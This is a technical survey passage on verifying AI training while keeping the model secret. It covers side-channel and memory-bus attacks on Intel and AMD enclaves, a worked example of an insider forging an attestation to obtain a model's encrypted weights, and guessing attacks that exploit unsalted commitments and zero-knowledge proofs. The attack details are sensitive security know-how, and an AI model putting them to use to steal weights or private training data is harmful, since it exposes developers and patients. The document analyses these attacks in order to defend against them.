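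On Intel machines, all SGX and TDX attestation depends on one enclave signed by Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted this enclave's key from a fully updated machine and could then sign any attestation, even for software running outside an enclave. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, which let them run GPU workloads without enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's confidential-computing check.

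AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but doesn't hide the signals on the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an SEV-SNP enclave on a processor with this feature. These keys belonged to the program in the enclave, whereas the Intel key certified enclaves.

Two other attacks in autumn 2025 worked on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers from the same universities as TEE.fail, passively read encrypted traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a $50 device to redirect memory accesses. It compromised both SGX and SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025), and on SGX it gave the attacker unrestricted access to protected memory.

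The manufacturers do not plan to fix these problems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, confirms that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and says that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its enclaves' protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places these attacks out of scope and says that AMD will not provide a mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, could not replace the encryption on existing chips.

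That position doesn't cover attacks that steal keys through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents BadFuse, which extracts a root secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors without physical access. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret and its firmware versions, so an attacker who has the secret could produce attestations that appear to come from fully updated firmware. The researchers reported the attack to AMD in April 2026 and discussed possible mitigations with the company.

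| Attack | Access needed | Target | Reported effort | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTheft: Yuan and colleagues | Software on the host | Small networks and part of a vision transformer, on AMD SEV | One execution per yes-or-no task | Substitute weights |
| DNN Latency Sequencing: Park and colleagues | Software on the host | Networks in Intel SGX | Repeated queries | Architecture |
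| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Software on the host | Networks in Intel SGX | Repeated queries | Weights and biases |
| CounterSEVeillance, as cited in *Lost in the Pages* | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | No physical equipment | Clues to what a program is doing |
| BadFuse: *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software only | AMD EPYC, third generation | No physical equipment | Root secret behind the attestation key |
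| *Energon* | Power and temperature readings | Transformers on a GPU | Not comparable | Architecture |
| TEE.fail: Chuang and colleagues | Memory board and operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation and other signing keys |
| WireTap | Memory board | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Memory board | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | $50 | Access to protected memory |

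### From a stolen key to the weights

Suppose someone at the cloud company has taken an attestation key from a genuine Intel server, which need not be one the developer rents. The thief starts an ordinary, unprotected program and answers the key broker's challenge with a forged attestation containing the approved training program's measurement and the thief's own transport key. If the broker also requires evidence from a GPU, the thief gets it from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

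The forgery passes all the broker's checks, so the broker sends the decryption key, encrypted with the thief's transport key. The cloud company already stores the encrypted checkpoint on its disk, so the thief can read all 14 GB without recovering any weights through a side channel. Hospitals that release medical text only to attested enclaves face the same risk. Revoking the stolen key prevents further releases, but the thief keeps any weights or text already released.

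Researchers have carried out a very similar exchange with Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines share a secret seed and send it only to enclaves that pass attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the WireTap team joined the blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received the seed. The stolen secret wasn't a model, but the broker would make the same mistake of accepting a forged attestation.

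An attacker may not need to forge an attestation. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. In the example, an attacker who extracted the transport key from the developer's genuine enclave could open the broker's message, although nobody has reported doing this to an AI developer.

### Defences and what they cost

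Hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor prevents the software version of HyperTheft. Yuan and colleagues explain that Intel's TDX returns zeros when outside software tries to read an enclave's memory, and AMD's newest processors have a similar feature. For older AMD machines, Park and colleagues point to a microcode patch. None of these defenses protects against a probe, because the processor still sends the ciphertext to the memory chips.

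Bringing back encryption that changes with every write would stop a probe from recognising repeated values, but it would require new processors and a way to manage the counters for hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Yuan and colleagues instead suggest using software to add a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before writing them to memory. Networks tolerate small errors, but the developer may have to adjust the training method to preserve accuracy. The noise would also make the run harder to repeat exactly, which could be a problem if the verifier wants to recompute part of it.

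Other channels need their own fixes. Park and colleagues note that Intel now makes the processor's power readings less precise when SGX is on, which hinders attacks that rely on them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* points out that programmers have hardened cryptographic libraries against side channels but have given machine-learning libraries much less attention. Hardening machine-learning libraries would mean rewriting functions so that their memory accesses don't depend on secret values. For GPUs that serve finished models, *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scrambling the memory layout so that stolen contents are harder to reassemble.

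To guard against forged attestations, the developer can have the broker accept only processors on a list. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. The list would be short, since the example's 32 servers would contain 64 processors if each has two, but the developer would have to update it whenever the operator replaced a machine. The developer must also first know that the listed processors are in a safe place, and a standard attestation doesn't contain this information.

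According to the essay by the Ritual employee, an attestation from a TDX machine in Google's cloud looks the same as one from a server in somebody's basement that runs the same firmware. Intel has published a format in which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a processor, but the tools for it were not yet available when the essay appeared. Microsoft's cloud does provide such a signature, but its attestation is more complicated and relies on Microsoft's own software.

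### Guarded premises

People usually respond to the physical attacks by saying that nobody can attach a probe to a server in a well-guarded building, which is a good answer if the thief is an outsider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running system and retrieve the results, probably with help from several people.

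It protects less well against people who are allowed in. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. KU Leuven (2025) lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and adds that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. A government could also order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. It could even demand the chips' root keys from Intel or AMD, though the essay describes this possibility as speculative.

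The developer in the example wanted an enclave so that it wouldn't have to trust the operator. If the enclave is safe only behind the operator's guards, the developer still has to trust the operator, though less than before. A rogue administrator working remotely would need a software flaw such as BadAML to read the memory. But the company as a whole could tamper with its own machines, and its signed statement that they are in a safe place is only as reliable as the company. In a passage the essay quotes, Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves, argues that the technology should aim to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customer data, rather than to remove the need to trust the host.

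That may be enough for a developer who rents from a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't help a developer whose model runs in a data centre controlled by a rival state, because the rival controls the guards.

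## What does a cryptographic commitment hide, and when can it be guessed?

Commitments do not depend on a chip maker or on guards. The developer in the example would publish commitments to its weights, training text and architecture, and later prove its claims about the committed values. These commitments must be hiding as well as binding, but several published designs for checking training use formulas that are only binding.

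A commitment scheme takes a message m and a random number r and computes a short value c = Com(m; r). To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The scheme is binding if no feasible computation can find two different messages m and m′, and random numbers r and r′, such that Com(m; r) = Com(m′; r′). It is hiding if an attacker who picks two messages and then sees a commitment to one of them can't tell which. Hiding is perfect if c has the same probability distribution for every message. Hiding is computational if the distributions differ but no feasible computation can detect the difference.

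A scheme that uses no random number, such as a plain hash, cannot be hiding, because the attacker can compute Com(m) and Com(m′) and compare them with the commitment c. A scheme that outputs 0 for every message hides messages perfectly but does not bind the developer to any of them.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop a commitment from leaking the secrets it is meant to hide. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a collection of decision trees, guarantees that the proof leaks nothing about the data or the model "beyond the commitments". This exception is harmless because the system mixes a separate random number into each commitment. A system that used plain hashes could offer the same guarantee and still leak secrets.

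### Committing to a row of weights

Many proof systems commit to weights with a method that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. Liang and colleagues apply it to one row of a weight matrix at a time. They first round the weights to whole numbers m₁, ..., mₙ. The method also needs a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for adding them. Theirs consists of about 2^255 points on an elliptic curve. The set-up fixes one random public element g for each position in the row, and the commitment is

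C = m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + ... + mₙgₙ

Binding depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find x from an element g and its multiple xg. If a developer found two different rows with the same C, subtracting one equation from the other would give a relation among the public elements, and finding such a relation is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. But the formula contains no random number, so anyone who guesses the row can confirm the guess.

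To make the commitment hiding, the developer adds a blinding value r, chosen at random for each row, multiplied by one more public element h:

C = m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + ... + mₙgₙ + rh

To see why this works, take the group of numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, and let g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and h = 5. Without blinding, the row (1, 4) gives 2 + 12 = 14, which wraps around to 3, and the row (3, 0) gives 6, so an observer can tell them apart. With blinding, as r runs from 0 to 10, the commitment to (1, 4) takes every value exactly once, in the order 3, 8, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 5, 10, 4, 9. The commitment to (3, 0) also takes every value once, in a different order. An observer who sees a 7 may be looking at (1, 4) with r = 3 or (3, 0) with r = 9, and both are equally likely if r is random.

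The same argument holds on the elliptic curve. The multiples of h reach every element of the group exactly once, and adding a fixed row only shifts them. C is therefore uniformly distributed whatever the weights are, which makes the commitment perfectly hiding.

A blinded commitment can still leak the weights when the developer opens it. The proof requires the developer to open the commitment to a weighted sum of all the weights in the matrix, with coefficients that depend on the verifier's random choices. In the simplest version, the developer combines the rows using these coefficients and sends the resulting row unencrypted. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each opening gives the verifier one equation per column, so 4,096 openings with independent coefficients would be enough to solve for every weight. Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove the final sum without sending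 the combined row, which also makes the opening much shorter.

### Guessing weights

Suppose the developer rounds its weights to 4 bits, so that each can take 16 values. A row of eight weights then has 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker who can test a million guesses per second could try them all in about 72 minutes.

Pedersen commitments allow a faster search because combining the commitments to two lists of numbers gives a commitment to their sum (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *zkDL*). The attacker can therefore compute the contribution of each of the 65,536 possible first halves of the row and store the results in a table. For each possible second half, the attacker subtracts its contribution from C and looks up the remainder in the table. This takes about 131,000 calculations, or a fraction of a second. A row of 16 weights takes about 8.6 billion calculations, or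 two and a half hours at the same speed, while trying every possible row would take more than half a million years.

A row of 4,096 such weights has 2^16,384 possible contents, too many to search. Even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the right row, because the group has only about 2^255 elements and a vast number of rows share each commitment.

But an attacker who already suspects what the row contains can check the guess with one calculation. If the developer started from a public model and left some layers unchanged, a verifier can commit to every row of that model and look for matches, because the rounding rule and the elements g are public. Liang and colleagues measured 124 to 142 seconds of commitment time per billion weights on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. At that rate, a model of 7 billion weights takes about a quarter of an hour, and a hundred such models would take a little more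 than a day. A match would show which model the developer started from and which layers it froze. The test misses a row if even one of its rounded weights has changed.

Unblinded commitments to successive checkpoints leak information even to an observer who has no candidate weights to test. A row that stays the same keeps its commitment, so the observer can see which layers the developer froze, much as an operator could from repeated ciphertext in an enclave's memory. For rows that do change, the observer can subtract the old commitment from the new one to get a commitment to the change in the weights. After a small training step, most 4-bit weights round to the same value. If three of a row's 4,096 weights moved up or down by one unit, there are about 92 billion possibilities, and trying them all would take about a day at a million guesses per second. The observer would then know which weights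 moved and in which direction, which is information about the gradient.

The developer therefore needs a new blinding value r for every row of every checkpoint. If it used the same r for a row twice, the subtraction would cancel rh and expose the change again.

### Guessing training data

For training data, designers usually prefer a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root commits to the whole collection while letting the developer open one item at a time. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, hashes each item together with its position in the list. For four documents, with H as the hash function and ∥ for joining two strings, the leaves and the levels above them are:

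L₀ = H(0 ∥ d₀), L₁ = H(1 ∥ d₁), L₂ = H(2 ∥ d₂), L₃ = H(3 ∥ d₃)

A = H(L₀ ∥ L₁), B = H(L₂ ∥ L₃), root = H(A ∥ B)

To prove that d₂ is in the collection, the developer sends d₂, L₃ and A. The verifier hashes d₂ to get L₂, combines it with L₃ to get B, and combines A with B to get the root. If the result matches the published root, d₂ was in the collection. The developer needs to send few hashes even when the collection is large. If the example's 2 trillion tokens consist of 2 billion documents, the tree has 31 levels, so the developer sends 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1 KB.

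The verifier asked about d₂ but has also received L₃, the hash of the neighbouring document d₃. Suppose d₃ is a medical record in a known format that contains a date of birth, a sex and one of 70,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are roughly 5.1 billion possible records, and an attacker making a million guesses per second could try them all in 85 minutes. Someone who already knows the patient's birthday and sex needs at most 70,000 guesses, which take less than a tenth of a second, to learn the diagnosis. Including the position number in the hash doesn't prevent this, because the verifier knows the number. It only stops two copies of the same document from having the same hash.

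An attacker can't find a long article by trying every possible text, but a person who already has the article can hash it and compare. An author who suspects that the developer used their work might welcome this, but a developer bound by a confidential licence would not. A match is nearly conclusive, but a failed match shows little, because one extra space changes the hash and developers usually clean their text before training. Someone who has a public collection in the same order and format as the developer could also recognise thousands of documents from a single upper hash on the path.

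The leak is larger when the leaves contain weights. Suppose each leaf holds one 4-bit weight. The hashes sent to open one leaf cover one other weight, then two, four, eight, sixteen and so on. The hash that covers eight weights has 2^32 possible contents, which is still searchable, while the hash that covers sixteen has 2^64. Opening one weight therefore also reveals the fifteen weights covered by the first four hashes.

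In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf is a hash of a training example and its metadata (source, licence and preprocessing). A guesser must also guess the metadata, but there may be few plausible values. The developer can show in two ways that the training batches came from the committed collection. In public sampling, the developer reveals the Merkle path of every selected item, so after one full pass through the data the verifier has seen every leaf hash and can test any document against all of them. In private sampling, the developer proves in zero knowledge that it knows valid paths, without revealing the paths or which items it used. This prevents leaks through neighbouring leaves, but the developer has to prove more.

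### A salt for every leaf

A salt also closes the leak, and costs much less. The developer picks a random salt sᵢ for each document and computes the leaf as

Lᵢ = H(i ∥ sᵢ ∥ dᵢ)

When the prover opens d₂, it also reveals the salt s₂ so that the verifier can recompute the leaf. The verifier also receives the leaf L₃ but doesn't know its salt, s₃. To test a guess about d₃, the verifier would have to guess s₃ too. A 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values, which is too many to try, so even someone who knows the patient can't test a guess.

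One salt for the whole collection would not work, because opening one document would reveal the salt for all the others. Separate 32-byte salts for 2 billion documents take up 64 GB, compared with 4 TB for the text. The developer can avoid storing them by computing each salt from a single secret key and the document's position, but anyone who stole that key could test guesses against every leaf. The developer must keep the salts or the key for as long as it may need to open the commitment.

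A single salt is enough if the developer will only open the whole commitment at once. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), for example, hashes a model's weights together with one random salt. The salt hides the weights, and the hash function binds the developer to them.

Salts make some checks harder. With unsalted leaves, the developer in the example could publish the full list of leaf hashes, and the verifier could hash each file of the excluded dataset and look for exact copies. A list meant for this purpose would leave out the position numbers, because otherwise the verifier would have to hash each file once for every position. With salted leaves, the verifier can't run this check alone, so the developer has to prove that the dataset is absent.

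*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments intended to let outsiders test them. Its data commitment combines an ordinary cryptographic hash with a rolling hash, which can be updated with little computation while moving along a text, so that later verifiers can check any fragment of the training data. Its weight commitment lets them link a checkpoint to a published fingerprint by geometric comparison. If these tests need no secret from the developer, a competitor can run them too. A fingerprint that helps identify a model's weights necessarily contains information about them, so it isn't hiding in the formal sense.

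### Guessing the architecture

An architecture description is much shorter than a model or a dataset, and most of its entries come from a short list of common choices. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to keep it secret and publish only its hash. Their description covers a complete training step: the layers and their sizes, the optimizer, the number formats, the software versions, the division of work among GPUs, and the random seeds. The published commitment is

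H(H(description) ∥ root of the dataset ∥ root of the initial weights)

The paper states that a verifier can infer only the number of layers and the approximate size of the model from the public information. This would follow if the hash hid its input, but neither the formula nor the detailed list of fields includes a salt. Putting the description's hash inside a larger hash doesn't protect the description either, because the verifier can also read the inner hash and the two roots separately.

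Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues guard against some guessing attacks. They use a secret key to compute the published tags for recordings of network traffic, so a verifier who knows the plausible traffic patterns can't test guesses against the tags. They also add randomness to the verifier's commitment to the training steps it will check, which hides its choice. Their argument for the developer's privacy relies on the developer's commitments being hiding too, but they specify no randomness for the architecture hash.

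The seeds in the description might serve as a salt by accident. They determine the order of the data and other random choices in training, and a guesser has to get them exactly right. Suppose a rival has narrowed everything else down to 100 million combinations, and that the description contains one seed:

| How the developer chose the seed | Descriptions to try | Time at a million guesses per second |
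|---|---|---|
| The rival knows it | 10^8 | 100 seconds |
| From 1,000 popular values, such as 42 | 10^11 | 28 hours |
| At random, 32 bits | 4.3 x 10^17 | About 14,000 years |
| At random, 128 bits | 3.4 x 10^46 | Out of reach |

A state with ten thousand times the computing power could search the 32-bit case in under a year and a half. How well the hash hides the architecture therefore depends on how a programmer chose the seed for an unrelated purpose. The developer might also publish the seed later to help others repeat the run, without realising that it protected the architecture.

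An unusual design is harder to guess, since a guess with even one wrong field gives an unrelated hash that doesn't show how close the guess was. But even an unusual design is a combination of known parts, because the verifier's program accepts only operations from a published list. Hashing the description together with a 256-bit salt would make guessing impractical. The proof already has to recompute the hash from the secret description, so including the salt would add very little computation.

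### If discrete logarithms become easy

A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, and a mathematical discovery might make them easy to compute on ordinary machines. Blinded Pedersen commitments published before then would still hide the committed data. Every possible row matches the published value for some blinding value r, so more computing power doesn't help an attacker decide among them. Liang and colleagues therefore call the hiding perfect and the binding computational.

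A developer who could compute discrete logarithms on the elliptic curve could break the commitment's binding by finding an r to match any weights it chose. This is already possible in the toy group, where discrete logarithms are simple division. A developer who committed to (1, 4) with r = 3 published the commitment 7. It can later claim that the row was (3, 0) with r = 9, and the verifier's check will pass. If discrete logarithms became easy on the curve too, a verifier could no longer trust a new opening of an old commitment, but it could still rely on an opening that it had checked and recorded while they were hard to compute.

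No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If hiding is perfect, every message could have produced the commitment, so a developer with unlimited computing power can open it to any of them. Pedersen's choice of perfect hiding seems better for weights and medical records, because the binding has to last only until the verifier finishes its checks, while a patient's diagnosis may need protection for a lifetime.

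Without blinding, secrecy would also suffer if discrete logarithms were easy to compute. The attacker could turn C into an ordinary equation in the weights, with known coefficients. Standard methods for finding small whole-number solutions could then probably recover a row of a few dozen 4-bit weights, which is too many for the table search.

Salted hashes don't rely on discrete logarithms, so their binding would hold even if someone could compute them. But their hiding is only computational, and depends on nobody finding a serious weakness in the hash function. Known quantum algorithms speed up guessing, but they would still need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit salt.

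## What does a zero-knowledge proof of training leave public?

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness. The verifier must still know the claim being proved, which in most systems includes the architecture and in some also includes the learning rate and the number of training steps. Equally zero-knowledge proofs can therefore make very different amounts of information public.

### The simulator

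Cryptographers write the claim as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, w), where x is the public statement and w is a witness that makes it true. The verifier's view is everything it sees during the proof. The proof is zero-knowledge if there is an algorithm, called a simulator, that receives x but not w and produces views that the verifier can't tell from real ones:

Sim(x) ≈ View(x, w) for every pair (x, w) in R

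If the verifier could extract something about the weights from a real proof, the same method would have to work just as well on a simulated proof, because otherwise the method could be used to tell the two apart. But the verifier can run the simulator itself, so it could have learned the same thing without contacting the developer.

The toy group of numbers 0 to 10, with g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and h = 5, is large enough to show how a simulator works. The developer has published C = 7, a commitment to the row (1, 4) with blinding value 3. It wants to prove that it can open the commitment without revealing the row or the blinding value.

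1. The developer picks three random numbers, say 6, 2 and 9, and sends A = 2·6 + 3·2 + 5·9 = 63, which wraps around to 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 4.
3. The developer multiplies each secret number by 4 and adds the matching random number. It sends 6 + 4·1 = 10, then 2 + 4·4 = 18, which wraps around to 7, and 9 + 4·3 = 21, which wraps around to 10.
4. The verifier computes 2·10 + 3·7 + 5·10 = 91, which wraps around to 3. It also computes A + 4C = 8 + 28 = 36, which wraps around to 3 as well, so it accepts.

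The simulator works backwards. It picks the challenge 4 and the replies 10, 7 and 10 at random, then computes the A that makes the check pass, which is 3 − 28 = −25, or 8 after wrapping around. This produces the same exchange without seeing the row (1, 4). Real and simulated exchanges have exactly the same distribution, provided that the verifier picks its challenges at random. A dishonest developer can't use this trick, because it has to send A before it learns the challenge.

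The zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't cover the public statement x, because the simulator receives x as input. A proof would still count as zero-knowledge if the developer put all its weights in x. It would also count if x contained a commitment that isn't hiding, even though anyone could test guesses about the committed values against it. To find out what a system leaks, one has to read the relation it proves.

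### From logistic regression to language models

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a proof of training as a way to show that a developer trained a model according to a public algorithm. The earliest systems reduced computation by checking only randomly chosen parts of the training. Garg and colleagues published the first practical complete proofs in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Two systems for image networks, Kaizen and ZkAudit, followed in 2024. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews more recent work, including VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps that change only a small set of added weights.

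The figures below for Garg and colleagues, Kaizen and ZkAudit come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues, who reran the logistic-regression system on their own hardware and took the other two systems' figures from the papers that introduced them. Hardware and security levels differ between rows, so the times are comparable only by order of magnitude.

| System | Public | Hidden | Largest model | Proving time |
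|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Learning algorithm, commitments to data and model | Data, weights | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for commitments |
| zkDL: Sun and colleagues | Architecture, number of steps, optimizer, learning rate | Data, weights, intermediate values | Simple network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step when the developer proves at least 16 steps together |
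| Kaizen, 2024 | Training algorithm, commitments | Data, weights | VGG-11 image network, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | Training algorithm, commitments, audit results | Data, weights | MobileNet v2 image network, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA, as reported by Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning algorithm, commitments | Data, weights | 13 billion weights, of which few change | 122–249 seconds per step |
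| zkLLMPoT: Liang and colleagues | Architecture, loss function, test texts, score, rounding rule | Weights, activations | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Checking program, hashes from each step, compute limit and running total | Architecture, data, weights | None built; estimates for 405 billion weights | Estimate: about 7 hours per checked step on 1,024 GPUs |

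Liang and colleagues classify ZkAudit inconsistently. Their summary of earlier work describes it as a method in which an outside party sees or reruns the training, but they also list it among the zero-knowledge systems. The table treats it as zero-knowledge, in line with the title of the ZkAudit paper, *Trustless Audits Without Revealing Data or Models*.

The older systems are now mainly of historical interest. Kaizen would take about 14 years to prove the example run's 500,000 steps one after another, even at the speed it reaches on a network roughly 700 times smaller than the example model.

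zkDL is much faster because it groups similar operations from different layers and steps and proves them together. Sun and colleagues needed 45 to 49 seconds per step when they proved everything in sequence, about 6 seconds when they grouped operations within a step, and 0.83 to 0.86 seconds when they also grouped 16 or more steps. But the two parties must agree beforehand on the architecture, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rate. A developer that wanted to claim only that it had stayed under a compute limit would thereby give the verifier what it needs to calculate the exact total, along with part of the training recipe.

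A developer who sends one proof per training step reveals the number of steps even if the public statement omits it, because the verifier can count the proofs. Xia and colleagues point out that some systems can fold the proofs of all steps into one certificate for the whole run. If the public statement also omits the number of steps, someone who sees only that certificate can't count them.

### How zkLLMPoT proves a score

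zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving training by proving only a finished checkpoint's score. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a loss function, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the architecture and the loss function into a circuit, a fixed network of additions, multiplications and table look-ups.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
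3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the score and to the activations of every layer.
5. Starting from the score, the developer works backwards through the layers. At each layer it replaces a claim about the output with a claim about the input and a claim about the weights.
6. The auditor checks that each layer's input claim is the output claim of the layer before it.
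7. The auditor checks the remaining claims against the commitments and the test texts.
8. If every check passes and the score lies in the agreed range, the auditor accepts.

The order matters because a developer who knew the texts in advance could adjust the checkpoint to them. The auditor also has to reveal its texts to the developer, so a regulator can't rely on confidential test questions again once the developer has been able to train on them.

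Step 5 uses a technique called sumcheck. Take one artificial neuron with inputs (2, 3) and weights (5, 1), whose output is 2·5 + 3·1 = 13. The developer draws a line through the two inputs, 2 + X, which equals 2 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. The line through the weights is 5 − 4X. It multiplies the two and sends the result:

g(X) = (2 + X)(5 − 4X) = 10 − 3X − 4X²

The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10 + 3 = 13. It then picks a random point, say 7, where g(7) = −207. If the developer was honest, this must equal the input line's value at 7, which is 9, times the weight line's value there, which is −23. The auditor can compute the 9 itself if the inputs are public, and the developer proves that the −23 is consistent with the commitment to the weights. A sum with 2ⁿ terms takes n such rounds, so the auditor does little work even for a large matrix.

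Without further protection, the auditor could now work out the weights, because it knows that g(0) = 10 is 2 times the first weight and g(1) = 3 is 3 times the second. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer therefore masks g with a random polynomial that it has also committed to, so the auditor sees a random polynomial that passes the check.

The value −23 needs protection too, because it equals −6 times the first weight plus 7 times the second. Liang and colleagues argue that the auditor's view of such an opening can be rebuilt from the random point and the opened value alone. But a simulator without the weights can't compute the opened value, and they don't mention masking it. If the developer sends it openly, the auditor gets one equation in the weights for each opening. One equation is far too little to solve for a large matrix, but the auditor can use it, like an unblinded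 commitment, to check a guess at the whole matrix, such as an unchanged layer of a public model. The developer can prevent this by keeping the opened value in a commitment and proving the remaining equations about committed values.

Programming shortcuts can cause similar leaks. Softmax, which turns scores into proportions, first shifts each row of scores by an amount that depends on the data. Publishing these shifts would be convenient but reveal something about the activations, so Liang and colleagues keep them hidden in cryptographic commitments and prove only that they lie in the right range.

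### What the score certifies

zkLLMPoT includes nothing about training in its public statement, so the developer in the example couldn't use it to prove either claim. This helps secrecy, because the training text never enters the witness and can leak only through the weights and the score.

The proof also concerns a rounded copy of the model. Circuits of this kind work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies each weight by a public scale and rounds the result down. Liang and colleagues cite published cases in which fine-tuning on a specialist subject changed the loss by about 0.3. They say this is far larger than the smallest change their rounding can resolve, so the copy should score close to the original. But the proof doesn't link the copy to the model the developer offers customers. The copy is also nearly as useful to a thief as the original, so the developer has to guard both.

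The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, for a text of 512 tokens on one A100 GPU. Liang and colleagues measured each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, estimated some costs from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results rather than timing a complete proof. The totals leave out the commitment to the weights, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, though a developer has to make it only once per checkpoint.

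It is unclear whether the times include blinding. The introduction to their paper says that the prototype provides blinding, but no passage on timing says that the measurements included it. The abstract refers to times for "covered operators", a label that Xia and colleagues also use.

Blinding a commitment should add little time. For a row of 4,096 weights, it adds one multiplication. The blinding value is a much longer number than the weights, but even if multiplying by it takes sixteen times as long, the whole commitment takes only about 0.4% longer. Masking requires one extra committed polynomial for each of the 1,166 to 1,926 separate arguments in a proof for the smaller models, and Liang and colleagues don't report how long this takes. The published figures are probably the right order of magnitude for a fully blinded proof, but they don't demonstrate one.

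### Why the architecture leaks

The auditor of a zkLLMPoT proof must know the architecture because it determines the circuit. Each matrix multiplication needs its own sumcheck, and the auditor needs to know which result feeds into which operation. *TeleSparse* (2025), a system for proving that a model produced a given answer, also assumes a public architecture and private weights. It says that earlier work does the same.

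Withholding the architecture from the auditor would do little to keep it secret. A sumcheck takes 12 rounds over 4,096 terms and 13 over 8,192, so the auditor can infer the approximate width of each layer from the length of the exchange. The number of arguments also differs between models. Liang and colleagues report 1,926 for OPT-1.3B, 1,786 for Llama-1.1B, 1,180 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 1,166 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. An observer could tell these four models apart by counting the arguments alone, even though the models are similar in size.

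One remedy is to build a circuit that fits many architectures and hide which of them the developer used. To conceal a choice among three activation functions, for example, the circuit computes all three and multiplies each result by a secret number that is 1 for the function the model uses and 0 for the other two. To conceal the width of a layer, the developer pads it with zeros to some maximum. The extra computation grows quickly. If a model is 4,096 wide and the circuit allows for 8,192, every square matrix has four times as many entries as it needs. Allen and colleagues mention proofs that keep the architecture private for convolutional networks, a common design for images.

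### A private specification and a public checker

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the developer describes the architecture in a file kept in the witness. The verifier knows only a general checking program, which reads the file and checks each operation it lists. The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves it ran a given program correctly. The same program handles a model of 10 million weights or a trillion, so the verifier can inspect every line of it without learning anything about the developer's model.

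Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the specification, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, its GPUs also compute the roots of Merkle trees over six sets of intermediate values in each layer at each step: the layer's input and output, and four results from its attention mechanism, which relates the tokens of a text to each other. The developer publishes these roots in a chain. A device on the network independently hashes the traffic between servers, which ties the chain to computation that actually took place.

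The verifier can then challenge any step by naming the step, a set of values from it and some random positions in that set. The developer loads the weights it stored for that step, repeats the step on its GPUs and gives the results to the virtual machine as part of the witness. The checking program confirms that the sampled values match the published roots and recomputes each sampled value from its inputs. The verifier receives only the proof, so it knows which positions were checked but not what values they held.

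For a compute claim, the developer also commits to an upper limit before training. Each step's proof then updates a running total of operations and confirms that the total is still below the limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that the chain's length reveals the number of layers and that storage needs or regulatory filings reveal the approximate scale, because the regulations they have in mind already require developers to disclose both. Their design seems to reveal somewhat more, since anyone can count and time the training steps if the developer publishes the chain as training proceeds. In the example run, a new set of hashes would appear roughly every 0.66 seconds, and a gap would show that the run had been interrupted.

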